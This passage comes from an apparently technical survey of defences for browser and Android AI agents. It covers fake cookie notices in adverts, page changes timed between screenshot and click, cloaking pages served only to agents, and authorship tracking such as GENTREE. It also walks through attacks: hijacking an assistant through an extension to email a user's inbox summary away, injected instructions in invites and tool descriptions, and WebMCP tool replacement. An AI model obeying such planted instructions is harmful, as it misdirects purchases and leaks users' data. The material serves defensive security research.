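Foerster and colleagues tested two ways to catch false observations before the program uses them. Their DOM consistency check gives a second model the DOM text, the coordinates of the proposed click and the original instruction. If the instruction specifies a cookie button but the coordinates fall inside an advertisement, the checker should stop the run. Their second method, multi-modal consensus, uses another vision model, usually from a different company, to compare the first model's answer with the screenshot and the instruction.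 The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the DOM and GPT-5 to check the screenshot.

The researchers ran each check ten times against fake cookie notices in advertisements. They measured false alarms on 17 ordinary tasks, eight of them in Chrome.

| | DOM consistency | Multi-modal consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in the attack | A picture with a link | A block of HTML |
| Attack runs flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
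| False alarms on Chrome tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| False alarms on other tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Each check faced a different attack, so the table does not show which is better. The samples are also small, and six catches in ten runs are compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. The false alarms accumulated over as many as five attempts per task. On the first attempt at the Chrome tasks, the DOM check raised no false alarms and the consensus check raised two.

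Nearly all the false alarms involved a checker flagging a genuine cookie notice as fake. In the one exception, the DOM checker flagged a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay. The researchers had instructed the checkers to look for false notices in advertisements, and they found that broader instructions would cause more false alarms. Checking also raised the model fees for the 17 tasks from $5.40 with CaMeL alone to $18.37 with multi-modal consensus.

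The DOM check's performance depended largely on the type of advertisement. For a picture advertisement, the advertiser supplies only the image and a link. Google's markup surrounds them and includes the word "Advertisement", so the checker can detect that the fake cookie notice is in an advertising slot. For an HTML advertisement, the advertiser also writes the markup inside the frame. The DOM text in this test kept only the innermost elements, so the fake notice replaced the "Advertisement" label and the check failed.

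Some attacks failed without a checker's help because a few plans searched specifically for an element of type "button". A picture advertisement contains no such element, so the search returned nothing. Foerster and colleagues suggest narrowing searches this way, although an advertiser who can write HTML could add a real button.

The drugs.com banner defeated both checks in a different way. The researchers optimised it so that the perception model returned the position of a genuine link elsewhere on the page, one that didn't match the user's request, with a plausible reason for choosing it. If the model had returned the banner's own position, a checker could have noticed that the click would land on an advertisement. The screenshot and the DOM both confirmed that the link was there, but neither could establish whether it was the link the user's request called for.

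### When both views have the same author

Foerster and colleagues took the idea of redundant checks from fault-tolerant computing, where several independently written programs solve the same problem and a disagreement indicates a fault. The method works best when the programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. A DOM snapshot and a screenshot are not independent, because the browser draws the screenshot from the DOM and the page's author controls the source of both.

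Comparing the screenshot with the DOM can still expose an attacker who controls only part of the page, or a button that the site's developer mislabelled by accident.

| Who causes the problem | What they control | Whether comparing the views helps |
|---|---|---|
| A careless developer | A label that doesn't match the visible text | Yes, because the two views disagree |
| An advertiser who supplies a picture | The pixels in one slot | Often, because someone else wrote the surrounding markup |
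| An advertiser who supplies HTML | The pixels and markup in one frame | Only if the snapshot keeps the frame's boundary or address |
| The site's owner | The whole page | No, if the owner makes the views agree |
| A malicious extension with access to the page | The whole page after it arrives | No, if the extension changes both consistently |

Guardio's fake Walmart shop belongs in the fourth row. A second vision model would not help there either, because it would be given the same fake shop. It may be unaffected by pixels that an attacker tuned to the first model.

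Giving a model both a screenshot and the accessibility tree does not make it compare them. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without screenshots. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with a screenshot added, a difference that chance could easily explain.

AdaptiveVPI's results suggest the same conclusion. Agents that received a screenshot and a list of DOM elements fell for 91.99% of attacks on average, almost the same rate as screenshot-only agents, though the two groups faced different sets of defences. The list gave each element's number, role and label but omitted the address the button led to, the only fact that distinguished a dangerous pop-up from a harmless one.

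A defence can also check the address when the browser tries to open it. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built COBRA, which keeps the separate planner but also fixes the permitted destinations for each branch before the agent sees any page. Where COBRA has a description of the site's operations, it can also limit which operations the agent uses and which values it submits. A proxy, software between the browser and the network, checks each outgoing request. If the agent clicked the false cookie notice, the proxy would block the request to the attacker's site.

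On the team's benchmark of 101 tasks, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the two-model design without these limits and 0% of the time against COBRA, which kept 97% of the simpler design's performance on ordinary tasks. The zero is partly a result of the scoring. Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when its action violates the limits in force, which COBRA is built to enforce, so an attack that stays within them would not count. The wrong link in the drugs.com example probably led to another page on the same site, so a list of permitted sites would have allowed the click.

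## Pages that change after the agent looks, or that show agents different content

A DOM snapshot and a screenshot can agree and still be out of date, because the agent clicks several seconds after the harness captures the page. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem: something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Jiang and colleagues describe the classic case, in which a privileged program checks a file and then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one. Programs can avoid this by keeping a handle to the file instead of relying on its name, or by checking and opening the file in a single operation. Browsers offer agents no general equivalent, since a page's scripts keep running while the model chooses an action.

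### The seconds between the look and the click

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured the delay between screenshot and action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The timeline below combines that average with a pop-up from one of Jiang and colleagues' test pages, assuming the pop-up appears after one second.

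| Time | What the agent does | What the page shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness takes a screenshot, in about 0.05 s | A "Continue Reading" button |
| 0.05 s | The model starts working out where to click | The same button |
| 1 s | The model is still working | A pop-up with "Subscribe Now" where the button was |
| 6.51 s | The harness clicks the chosen point | "Subscribe Now" receives the click |

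Delays on phones are similar. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured average delays of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across five Android agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to write a note in a notes app that is malicious. While the model decides where to tap, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button sits where the "new note" button was. The agent's tap then buys something, although the notes app has no permission to make purchases. Redirecting a single tap worked on all six agents they attacked.

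A web page could try something similar by sending its own tab to another site while the model is working, although Jiang and colleagues did not test this. As with other attacks on agents, the page's owner gains most when the click lands somewhere the page's own scripts cannot reach. A well-timed change can also benefit the owner if it alters something the agent's decision depended on, such as a price.

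Anything that slows the agent down gives an attacker more time to change the page. Qian and colleagues found that this was true of forced reasoning delays, which some agents use as a safety measure. Using a second model to compare the screenshot with the DOM would also add delay, so a harness that does this still needs a fast check afterwards.

### Ten agents on fourteen changing pages

Jiang and colleagues write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. With *s<sub>c</sub>* as the state the agent checked and *s<sub>u</sub>* as the state in which it acts, the problem occurs when:

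*s<sub>c</sub>* ≠ *s<sub>u</sub>* and Bind(*a*, *s<sub>c</sub>*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s<sub>u</sub>*)

This covers clicks that land on the wrong button and clicks on the right button after the price has gone up. The team tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five live websites. Seven agents, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's demonstration agents, clicked at screen coordinates. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use) selected page elements.

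| What changed | Examples | Cases | Coordinate clicks | Element clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on | 5 | Failed all | Failed none |
| Values | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | Failed all | Failed all |
| Time limits | A one-time password expires | 2 | Failed all | Failed all |

The agents failed in 125 of 140 combinations of agent and case. Jiang and colleagues report one outcome for each combination, so we can't tell from the total how often an agent would fail if it repeated the task.

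A coordinate click lands on whatever is at that point when the click arrives. An element click follows its target if the layout shifts, and usually fails if the target has disappeared. Reading the DOM is not enough if the agent still clicks at coordinates. Midscene did this with structured page data and failed every layout case. Element clicks gave no protection when the button stayed the same and the price beside it changed.

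Some cases show more about security than others. In the ticket case, the next page did not display the new price, so the agent had no later chance to notice it. But in two of the live-site cases, the task was only to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and the agent failed if the price moved before it answered. An expired password stops the task without redirecting it.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) lists page changes as one of three causes of misdirected clicks and describes the model's mistakes in locating elements as the main one. Checking whether the page has changed would not catch those mistakes.

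### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, has three steps:

1. When the harness captures the page, it starts two monitors that are built into browsers. `MutationObserver` reports changes to the DOM, and `ResizeObserver` reports changes in the size of visible elements.
2. While the model is working, the monitors record added or removed elements, changed text and changed sizes. They also record changes to attributes that affect what a control is or does, such as `href`, `disabled` and `aria-` labels. They try to ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
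3. Immediately before the action, the harness checks the records. If there are none, it carries out the action. If there are any, it cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

The monitors cover frames from the page's own origin, but not the contents of a payment form or advertisement from another origin. They might also miss an animation that moves an element without resizing it or changing the DOM.

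The team added the defence to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case failed at least once without the defence, but none of the 140 runs failed with it. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference.

About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click. An attacker who schedules one page change needs it to happen within this window, which lasts *w* seconds. If the model's working time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, the chance of that is at most *w*/(*b* − *a*). For a model that takes 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, Jiang and colleagues succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when they always changed the page at 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when they chose a random moment.

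In these trials, the attacker has to guess when the agent will click. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of how agents behave on websites, found that an agent's pointer jumps straight to its target just before the click. Page scripts can detect pointer movement, so a malicious page might use the jump to time its change. Jiang and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

The harness can compare screenshots instead. The defence in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* takes a new screenshot before the click and compares the 160-by-160-pixel square around the target with the same area in the original. It also cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably, or if a new window has a suspicious title. It stopped all 180 attacks that put a visible window on the screen and added less than 0.1 seconds of delay. It failed against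 an invisible DOM change, in which a transparent layer over a checkout page sent the order form to the attacker's address. It raised only one alarm in 45 trials of that attack, and unrelated browser animation caused it.

The attacker in those tests could already run code on the user's desktop or through a browser extension. That attacker could also change the form's destination, which would defeat an element click too.

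### Adverts, countdowns and late-loading content

Pages change constantly for harmless reasons. Advertisements refresh, countdowns tick, and many sites load images only when the user scrolls near them (lazy loading). Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can trigger their monitor but give no false-alarm rate. They defined success as preventing the wrong action, so a monitor that cancelled every action would also have had a perfect score.

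Suppose a ticket page has a countdown that updates its text every second. If the model needs ten seconds to choose an action, the monitor records about ten changes each time and never allows the agent to proceed. Asking the agent to look again would not help, because the countdown would still be running.

The screenshot defence raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but its author set the thresholds on a quiet Ubuntu desktop. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels. An animated advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels could change about 18 times as many.

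Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google Chrome, takes a narrower approach in its agent code. Immediately before each action, the browser compares its live state with the agent's last observation. For a coordinate click, Chromium looks up what the agent saw at that point and cancels the action if the point now belongs to a different frame. Otherwise, it passes the observed element's identity and position to the process that runs the page, which checks that the click's current target still matches. The source code includes no detection rate.

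| Change while the model is working | DOM and size monitors | Screenshot comparison | Chromium's target check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pop-up covers the button | Stop the action | Stops the action | Should stop the action |
| A transparent layer covers the button | Stop it if the layer is a new element | Misses it | Should stop the action |
| The price near the button changes | Stop the action | May miss it | Probably misses it |
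| A countdown ticks elsewhere on the page | Stop the action | Probably ignores it | Ignores it |

Chromium's check would avoid many unnecessary stops, but it could let the agent buy the $700 ticket. For a purchase, a harness could combine this check with one that covers the few values the decision depends on, such as the price, the seller and the address the form sends its data to. The harness would have to identify these values, which differ from task to task. The shop's server can also change the price after the click, and no earlier check of the page can detect that.

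Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap. An agent would submit its action with a condition, such as that the target's identity and position haven't changed, and the browser would act only if the condition held. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target.

### Sites that show agents a different page

All these checks compare the page with an earlier view of it, so they don't help if the site has shown the agent a special version from the start. This is called cloaking, and it began as a way to manipulate search rankings by showing a search engine's crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) different content than human visitors saw.

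In a demonstration that The Hacker News covered in October 2025, the AI security company SPLX built a website for a fictional product designer. According to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography, while crawlers used by Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity received a version full of negative commentary about her. The site needed only one rule, which chose the version based on the user agent, the line of text that a browser or crawler sends with each request to identify itself.

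An agent that saved this page would have an accurate record of what it received, and its DOM snapshot would match its screenshot, but neither would show that other visitors saw something else. A person who opened the same address to check the agent's summary would see the flattering biography and might think the agent had invented the criticism.

The demonstration relied on crawlers that identify themselves. Many browser agents run in a Chromium-based browser on the user's computer, and Wang and colleagues note that these send generic user-agent text, so SPLX's rule could miss them. The rule might still affect the same products when they fetch pages through their makers' servers. Wang and colleagues saw identifiable requests from the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity while those companies' agents were working.

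### How reliably a site can recognise an agent

*A Whole New World* (2025), which describes a parallel web that only agents would see, lists other signs of an agent that a site can look for: traces left by automation software, files that an agent's browser extension loads into the page, and forms that are filled in instantly.

Wang and colleagues measured how well such signs identify agents. They had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website that recorded their behaviour. They ran each agent 1,000 times. The agents were Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify each agent and to distinguish the agents from people.

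| Information available to the classifier | F1, tasks seen in training | F1, a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details, such as fonts and screen size | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour, such as typing, scrolling and pointer movement | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Agents' behaviour quickly distinguished them from people. People moved the pointer continuously across the page, while every agent's pointer jumped to where it clicked. Some agents pasted text into fields, and Manus averaged only 1.39 milliseconds between keystrokes.

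The near-perfect scores apply to a closed set of seven agents on a few computers. The classifier cannot identify an agent it has never seen, although a cloaking site may only need to detect that the visitor is not a person. The students' computers also differed from the test machines, so their browser details were easier to tell apart than they might be on the open web. Agents could become harder to recognise if their makers had them imitate human typing and pointer movement.

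Deployed tools were much worse at recognising agents. When Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan, only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, could not complete the tasks. A site that relied on tools like these would recognise few agents.

A site also needs time to observe an agent's behaviour. The combined classifier took about one minute to reach its best performance and the behavioural one about three, while most agents finished a task within three minutes. A malicious shop could therefore show a genuine product page first and change the checkout once it had recognised the agent. The check before each click would detect this change only if it happened while the model was working. If the altered checkout arrived as a new page, the agent would treat it as an ordinary next step.

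Agents that identify themselves are easier targets for cloaking. Wang and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, an emerging system that lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically so that sites can verify which service sent them. Sites can use the signature to admit agents they trust, but a malicious site can also use it to choose which visitors see an altered page. The system is voluntary, and Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern did not take part at the time of the study.

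### Loading the page a second time

A harness can check for cloaking by opening the same address in a second browser without the agent's usual signs and comparing the results. In SPLX's demonstration, a browser with ordinary user-agent text would have received the normal biography. But the second browser needs to differ from the agent in more than its user-agent text. If it connects from a known data centre or moves the pointer in jumps, the site may detect it too and send it the same altered page.

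The comparison works best on public pages, such as a biography or a product listing. If a page requires a login, the second browser gets a sign-in form unless the harness gives it the user's session. Sharing the session exposes the account to another system, and reloading a checkout could use up a one-time link or reserve a second seat.

Honest sites also show different visitors different content. A shop may adjust prices based on location and recommend products based on past purchases. Many sites run A/B tests, which randomly assign visitors to different versions of a page to see which performs better. The same person can also see different content on two visits, as in Jiang and colleagues' cases with rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon.

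More visits can help separate A/B tests from cloaking. Suppose a site assigns each browser independently and at random to one of two equally common versions. With two comparison browsers, both would get a different version than the agent did a quarter of the time, which could look like cloaking. With five, the chance that all of them would get a different version falls to 1 in 32. Repeated visits do not remove differences caused by the user's account or location, because those affect every comparison in the same way.

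Comparing only the seller, the price and the form's destination would avoid most false alarms caused by differences in advertisements and recommendations. A difference in those three values doesn't show which version is genuine, but it gives the harness a specific reason to pause before paying. The site may still be fraudulent if the values match, because it may deceive every visitor in the same way, as Guardio's fake Walmart shop would have.

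## Finding out who wrote each part of a page

Loading a page twice can reveal that a site serves two versions, but not who wrote the text in either. Some of the text on a shop's page may come from a company the shop has never dealt with. Iqbal cites an estimate that about half of websites display content they did not load themselves, because the third parties they include load others. Browsers do not normally record who wrote each element. If the harness had that information, it could ask the user before clicking an advertiser's "Buy Now" button but not before clicking the shop's own.

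### Origin is not authorship

The browser assigns an origin to a whole document, so a button that an advertiser's script adds to a shop's document has the shop's origin. The same-origin policy does not require a record of whether the script or the shop's own code made the button, because both have the same authority. An agent does need that record, because text that can do nothing in the browser can still cause a model to act.

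Without extra instrumentation, a harness can identify an element as third-party only if the element sits in a third party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from a third party's address. Defences that rely on origins have the same limitation. For example, Chrome's agent hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, but Iqbal points out that this check misses text that a third-party script wrote into the main document.

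### How GENTREE records authorship

Iqbal's GENTREE represents a page as one record per element. It combines the DOM of every frame with the accessibility tree and adds each element's provenance, meaning which script created it and which parties changed it later.

The method works in an ordinary copy of Chromium. Before the page loads, the harness uses the browser's debugging interface to install a script that runs in every frame ahead of the page's own scripts. This script wraps the functions that other scripts use to change the DOM. In simplified form, the wrapper for creating an element looks like this:

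```js
const original = Document.prototype.createElement;
Document.prototype.createElement = function (...args) {
  const element = original.apply(this, args);
  saveRecord(element, "created by", firstScriptOnCallStack());
  return element;
};
```

The call stack is the browser's list of the functions currently running, with the address of the script each one came from. The wrapper takes the first script address below its own entry. If an advertiser's `loader.js` calls `createElement`, the wrapper records `loader.js` as the creator, even though the browser treats the new element as the shop's.

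Similar wrappers cover inserting elements, setting attributes, changing text and attaching event listeners (functions that run when someone clicks or types). Some operations, such as setting `innerHTML`, build elements from a string of HTML without returning them. GENTREE finds those elements with a `MutationObserver`, the same browser feature that Jiang and colleagues use to detect page changes.

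A server can send different code from the same URL, so GENTREE identifies a script by its party, its URL and a hash (a short value computed from the code). The party is the registrable domain, so `www.example.com` and `ads.example.com` count as the same party.

Scripts can also generate new code while they run, and that code has no address. GENTREE gives it an artificial address that can be traced to the script that created it, even through timers and several layers of generated code. It also removes any address that page code declares for itself, since a script could otherwise declare another script's address. If the call stack contains no usable address, GENTREE marks the change as unattributed and treats it as untrusted. This happened to 1.58% of the elements that scripts created or changed in Iqbal's crawl of real pages.

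Elements in the HTML that the server sent have no creating script, so GENTREE credits them to the party that owns the document.

The record below describes a button from the crawl, with the domain names replaced.

| Part of the record | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Element | A `<button>` with the text "Buy Now" | DOM |
| Document | `https://example.com/`, first party | DOM |
| Accessibility | Role "button", name "Buy Now" | Accessibility tree |
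| Creator | `advertiser.com/loader.js`, third party, through `createElement` | Wrapper |
| Later changes | The same script set the button's type and text | Wrapper |
| Capabilities | A click can open another page and send a request | Rules about HTML elements |

The button sits inside an advertising link, so clicking it would follow that link. An agent that had only the DOM or the accessibility tree would mistake the button for the site's own purchase button.

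Iqbal tested GENTREE on 24 small cases with known authors, and it identified the right author every time. Each case used one technique for adding or changing content, but real sites combine these techniques, and nobody has a list of true authors to check the crawl results against.

### What third parties add to 1,270 landing pages

In September 2026, Iqbal selected up to 100 websites in each of fifteen categories from the 50,000 most popular and tried to load their landing pages. Of the 1,386 pages, 116 failed to load, stalled or blocked the crawler.

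On average, browser attribution assigned 10.0% of a page's elements to third parties, while GENTREE assigned 22.7%. Most of the difference came from elements that third-party scripts created inside the site's own document. News sites had the highest share under GENTREE, at 34.3%, and shopping sites were close to the average.

Across the whole crawl, browser attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements. This figure appears to pool the elements of all pages, which gives more weight to pages with a lot of third-party content. On the median page with third-party elements, browser attribution missed 46.5% of them.

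The browser missed some kinds of element far more often than others.

| What the element can do | Third-party elements found | Share the browser missed | Pages with a missed element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Open another page | 176,996 | 75.6% | 65.0% |
| Fetch a resource, such as an image | 158,704 | 9.9% | 68.3% |

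An image from an advertiser's server has the advertiser's address in its markup, so the browser can attribute it. A form field that the advertiser's script wrote into the page usually has no such address. Browser attribution is therefore weakest for the elements where an agent might type the user's data.

A missed element may be harmless. Many sites want the cookie dialogs, calendars and translation tools that third parties add, and the crawl did not look for attacks. Iqbal's definition of a third-party element is also broad. If an analytics script attaches a listener to count clicks on a shop's "Add to cart" button, the button counts as third-party even though the shop wrote its text. The broad definition explains only part of the gap, because first-party elements that a third party had changed in some way made up 10.3% of third-party elements on the average page, compared with 36.4% for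 elements that third-party scripts had created.

The crawl also covered only landing pages. It does not measure checkout pages or inboxes, where a wrong click would usually cost more.

### Where the record gives the wrong author

GENTREE identifies the party whose code put the text on the page. That party may not have written the text, as in several of these cases.

| How the text reaches the page | Browser's attribution | GENTREE's attribution |
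|---|---|---|
| An advertiser's frame contains it | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| An advertiser's script writes it into the site's document | Site | Advertiser |
| An insurer's script displays text that a broker submitted | Site | Insurer |
| The site's own script fetches and displays an insurer's text | Site | Site |
| A customer posts it, and the site's server sends it | Site | Site |
| A script on the site's second domain writes it | Site | A third party |
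| A browser extension inserts it | Site | Probably the site |

The two insurer rows come from an example website Iqbal built to compare insurance quotes. Each insurer supplies its quote through its own script. One honest insurer's script also displays promotional text from brokers, and a broker adds a note asking AI assistants to open that insurer's quote. GENTREE attributes the note to the insurer instead of the broker, but still marks it as third-party. If the comparison site fetched the same text with its own script, GENTREE would treat the note as trusted. Iqbal suggests treating a script's output as untrusted once the script has received third-party data, but has not built this. The change could mark much of some pages as untrusted, because a site's main script may fetch data from several companies.

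User posts are a bigger gap, because GENTREE trusts whatever the site's own server sends. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes August 2026 demonstrations in which researchers at the security company Zenity put instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. One invitation took over a PC through Comet in about five seconds, and Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. If an agent read such an invitation on the calendar service's own page, GENTREE would attribute the text to the calendar service.

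A site records which account submitted a post, but its page may not include this information in a form the harness can use. Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata, two other recent defences, use labels from the site's owner or a language model to separate user-submitted text from the rest of the page, so they depend on those labels being correct.

The registrable domain can also be misleading. Sam's Club serves some of its content from `samsclubimages.com`, which GENTREE treats as a different party. Iqbal generated plans for 1,091 harmless tasks, and 112 of those plans used a third-party element. In 22 of the 112, the supposed third party was the site's own second domain. The opposite error can occur when a shop hosts a copy of an advertiser's script on its own domain, which makes everything the script writes look first-party.

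### Recording changes inside the browser

GENTREE's wrappers run in the page's JavaScript environment, with the same privileges as the page's own scripts. A hostile third-party script in the main document could therefore alter the wrappers so that GENTREE attributes the script's text to the shop. An advertiser confined to a frame gains little by doing this, since GENTREE already treats everything in the frame as untrusted.

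Iqbal leaves such scripts out of the threat model because they can press the shop's buttons without the agent. That reasoning holds for a single page, which is all the system aims to protect. But an agent can also read the user's email in another tab, which a script in the shop's page cannot do, so the script's author would have a reason to disguise an instruction to the agent as the shop's own text.

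The wrappers also add a marker attribute to each element they record. Page scripts can read attributes, so a cloaking site might use the marker to recognise the agent.

If the browser's code did the recording, the page could not interfere with it. Earlier projects have done this for other purposes. PageGraph, from the browser maker Brave, records how scripts construct a page, and so does AdGraph, which Iqbal and others developed in 2020 to block advertisements and trackers. GENTREE builds on this work and adds what a harness needs to control an agent, such as the accessibility tree and a list of what each element can do.

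Iqbal argues that recording inside the browser is practical. AdGraph slowed page loading only slightly, and VisibleV8, a similar tool for monitoring JavaScript, ran faster than the equivalent wrappers. But someone has to update the modified browser for every new release, which VisibleV8's developers did across ten versions of Chrome without difficulty.

### BragJack and the trusted page

Browser extensions can bypass GENTREE's wrappers. An extension changes the same DOM as the page, but its scripts normally run in a separate JavaScript environment and do not call the wrapped functions. An element that an extension adds would therefore have no record, and GENTREE attributes such elements to the document's owner. It would probably present the extension's text as the shop's.

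An extension may be able to attack an agent without changing what the agent reads. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security published BragJack, an attack in which an extension takes over the AI assistant in the browser. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that these assistants have one part in the browser, which can view pages and act, and another on the vendor's servers, which directs it. The part in the browser accepts commands only from a trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome.

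Forever Security's extension used two common permissions, for changing web pages and network traffic, to put its own code in the trusted page. The browser then carried out the extension's commands because they came from the trusted page's origin. The extension could control the agent on Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. It could not do so on Chrome, but it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone there.

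Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* describes a test on Comet in which an extension made the agent summarise the last five emails in a test account and send the summary to another address. The researchers hid no instructions in any page, so neither an injection detector nor a record of page authors would have revealed the attack.

BragJack is a demonstration that works only if the user has already installed the malicious extension. Independent support for the findings varies by product. Unit 42 had reported the Chrome flaw to Google in October 2025, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras*, and Google fixed it in January 2026. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The Hacker News notes that the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are based on Forever Security's own account.

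The security company LayerX found a similar mistake in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. CyberScoop reports that the extension accepted messages from scripts in a trusted origin without checking who was running them, so another extension could take over the agent even with no special permissions. In both cases, the developers treated an origin as proof of who had sent a command.

### Android agents can lose the origin too

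On a phone, the agent may not receive a page's origin. Many Android agents read the screen through the accessibility service, including web pages shown in a WebView, Android's built-in component for displaying web content inside apps. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested what an agent can learn through this service about where the text came from.

Ahn and Lee built a page with a frame from a second origin and put a different marker in each document. Scripts in the two documents reported different origins, as expected. The accessibility data contained the text and the name of the app displaying it, but the fields they inspected did not include either document's origin. They found the same gap on an unmodified version of WebView. An agent reading this data therefore could not follow a rule such as "share only text from this approved site".

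To show where each piece of text came from, the browser would have to supply the origin it uses internally, because a web address is not always enough. Some documents inherit their origin from the page that created them, and a sandboxed frame can have an opaque origin that matches no address.

Ahn and Lee also tested a monitor that used only app names. It kept a history of the apps the agent had read and blocked the agent from sending messages after it had read an untrusted one. The monitor stopped every attack message in the tested runs, but it also blocked harmless messages, and its history carried over into a later task that involved no untrusted content. The history recorded that the agent had read an untrusted app, but not whether any of that app's text had ended up in the message.

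A second prototype used a modified browser to attach an origin to each selected piece of web content. It did not yet authenticate the browser's records. It also captured the text and its origin in separate steps, so the text could change between them.

### Who registered a page's tools

Authorship is also a problem in WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent. For example, the agent could call a search tool that the page has registered instead of finding and clicking a search button. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the list of tools does not include each tool's origin. A compromised advertising script in a shop's document can register a tool name before the shop does, remove the shop's tool, or replace it with its own. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) warns that a tool can change in this way during a task, and recommends a provenance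 log that includes tool registrations.

In WebMCP-Phalanx, the browser issues an unforgeable token when a script registers a tool, and a script must present that token to remove or overwrite the tool. Hardy similarly wanted his compiler to hold a token for each file. In Lee and colleagues' tests, requiring the token reduced the success rate of removal and replacement attacks from 100% to 0%.

The token proves that a script registered a tool, but not who wrote the script. An advertising script that registers its own tool gets a valid token, and the browser labels the tool with the shop's origin. The script can also still register a tool name before the shop does. A browser that recorded the registering script's address and hash, as GENTREE does for page elements, could distinguish the advertiser's tool from the shop's.

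Lee and colleagues add two checks that do not depend on knowing the author. The browser monitors what each tool does and removes the tool's trusted label if, for example, a tool described as only reading data sends a network request. A separate language model, which cannot call tools, screens tool descriptions and results for injected instructions.

The screening stopped all 80 injections in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in results. In the two that succeeded, the agent called the tool because of its name before the screening had finished. Lee and colleagues propose delaying every call until the model has checked all the tool information the agent can see.

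### When the author is known

Even a perfect record of authorship would settle only part of whether to act. Ahn and Lee write the full condition for an action *a* as:

Allow(*a*) = SourceEligible(*a*) ∧ TaskAuthorized(*a*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the content behind the action must come from an acceptable source and the user must have authorised the action itself. An agent could copy a bank account number from an approved site and still send money that the user never agreed to send.

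The same distinction appears in work on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, explains that verifying a tool's provenance does not limit what the tool can do. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes checking a tool server's signature and restricting the agent to that server's approved tools, but acknowledges that a malicious server could still misuse those tools.

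A legitimate business can also mislead an agent under its own name. In another of Iqbal's examples, a shop's checkout page contains a payment company's form in a frame. The payment company needs only the amount to charge, and the same-origin policy stops its frame from reading the cart. So the company adds a field outside the visible area and uses the placeholder to ask for the names of the items. GENTREE would correctly identify the payment company as the field's author, and the user intends to pay through it. The placeholder would still be misleading, because the payment does not require the names.

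## Limiting what untrusted content can make the agent do on a page

Even if a harness can identify a payment company as the source of a misleading placeholder, it still has to keep the agent from typing the cart's contents into the field. Training the model to ignore such text helps, but some attacks get through. Several recent defences therefore assume that hostile text will manipulate the model, and restrict what the model can do when that happens. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* similarly argues that systems should limit the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". *SPIDES* (2026), a defence that controls how information moves between sites, assumes that the attacker can choose the model's answer whenever the model's input contains untrusted content.

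Under this assumption, safety depends on which text reaches the model and what ordinary code allows the model's answers to do. Untrusted Content Masking hides text the site cannot vouch for. Prismata removes or disables the parts of a page the task does not need. INTACT, the system that uses Iqbal's GENTREE records, shows the model one element at a time.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

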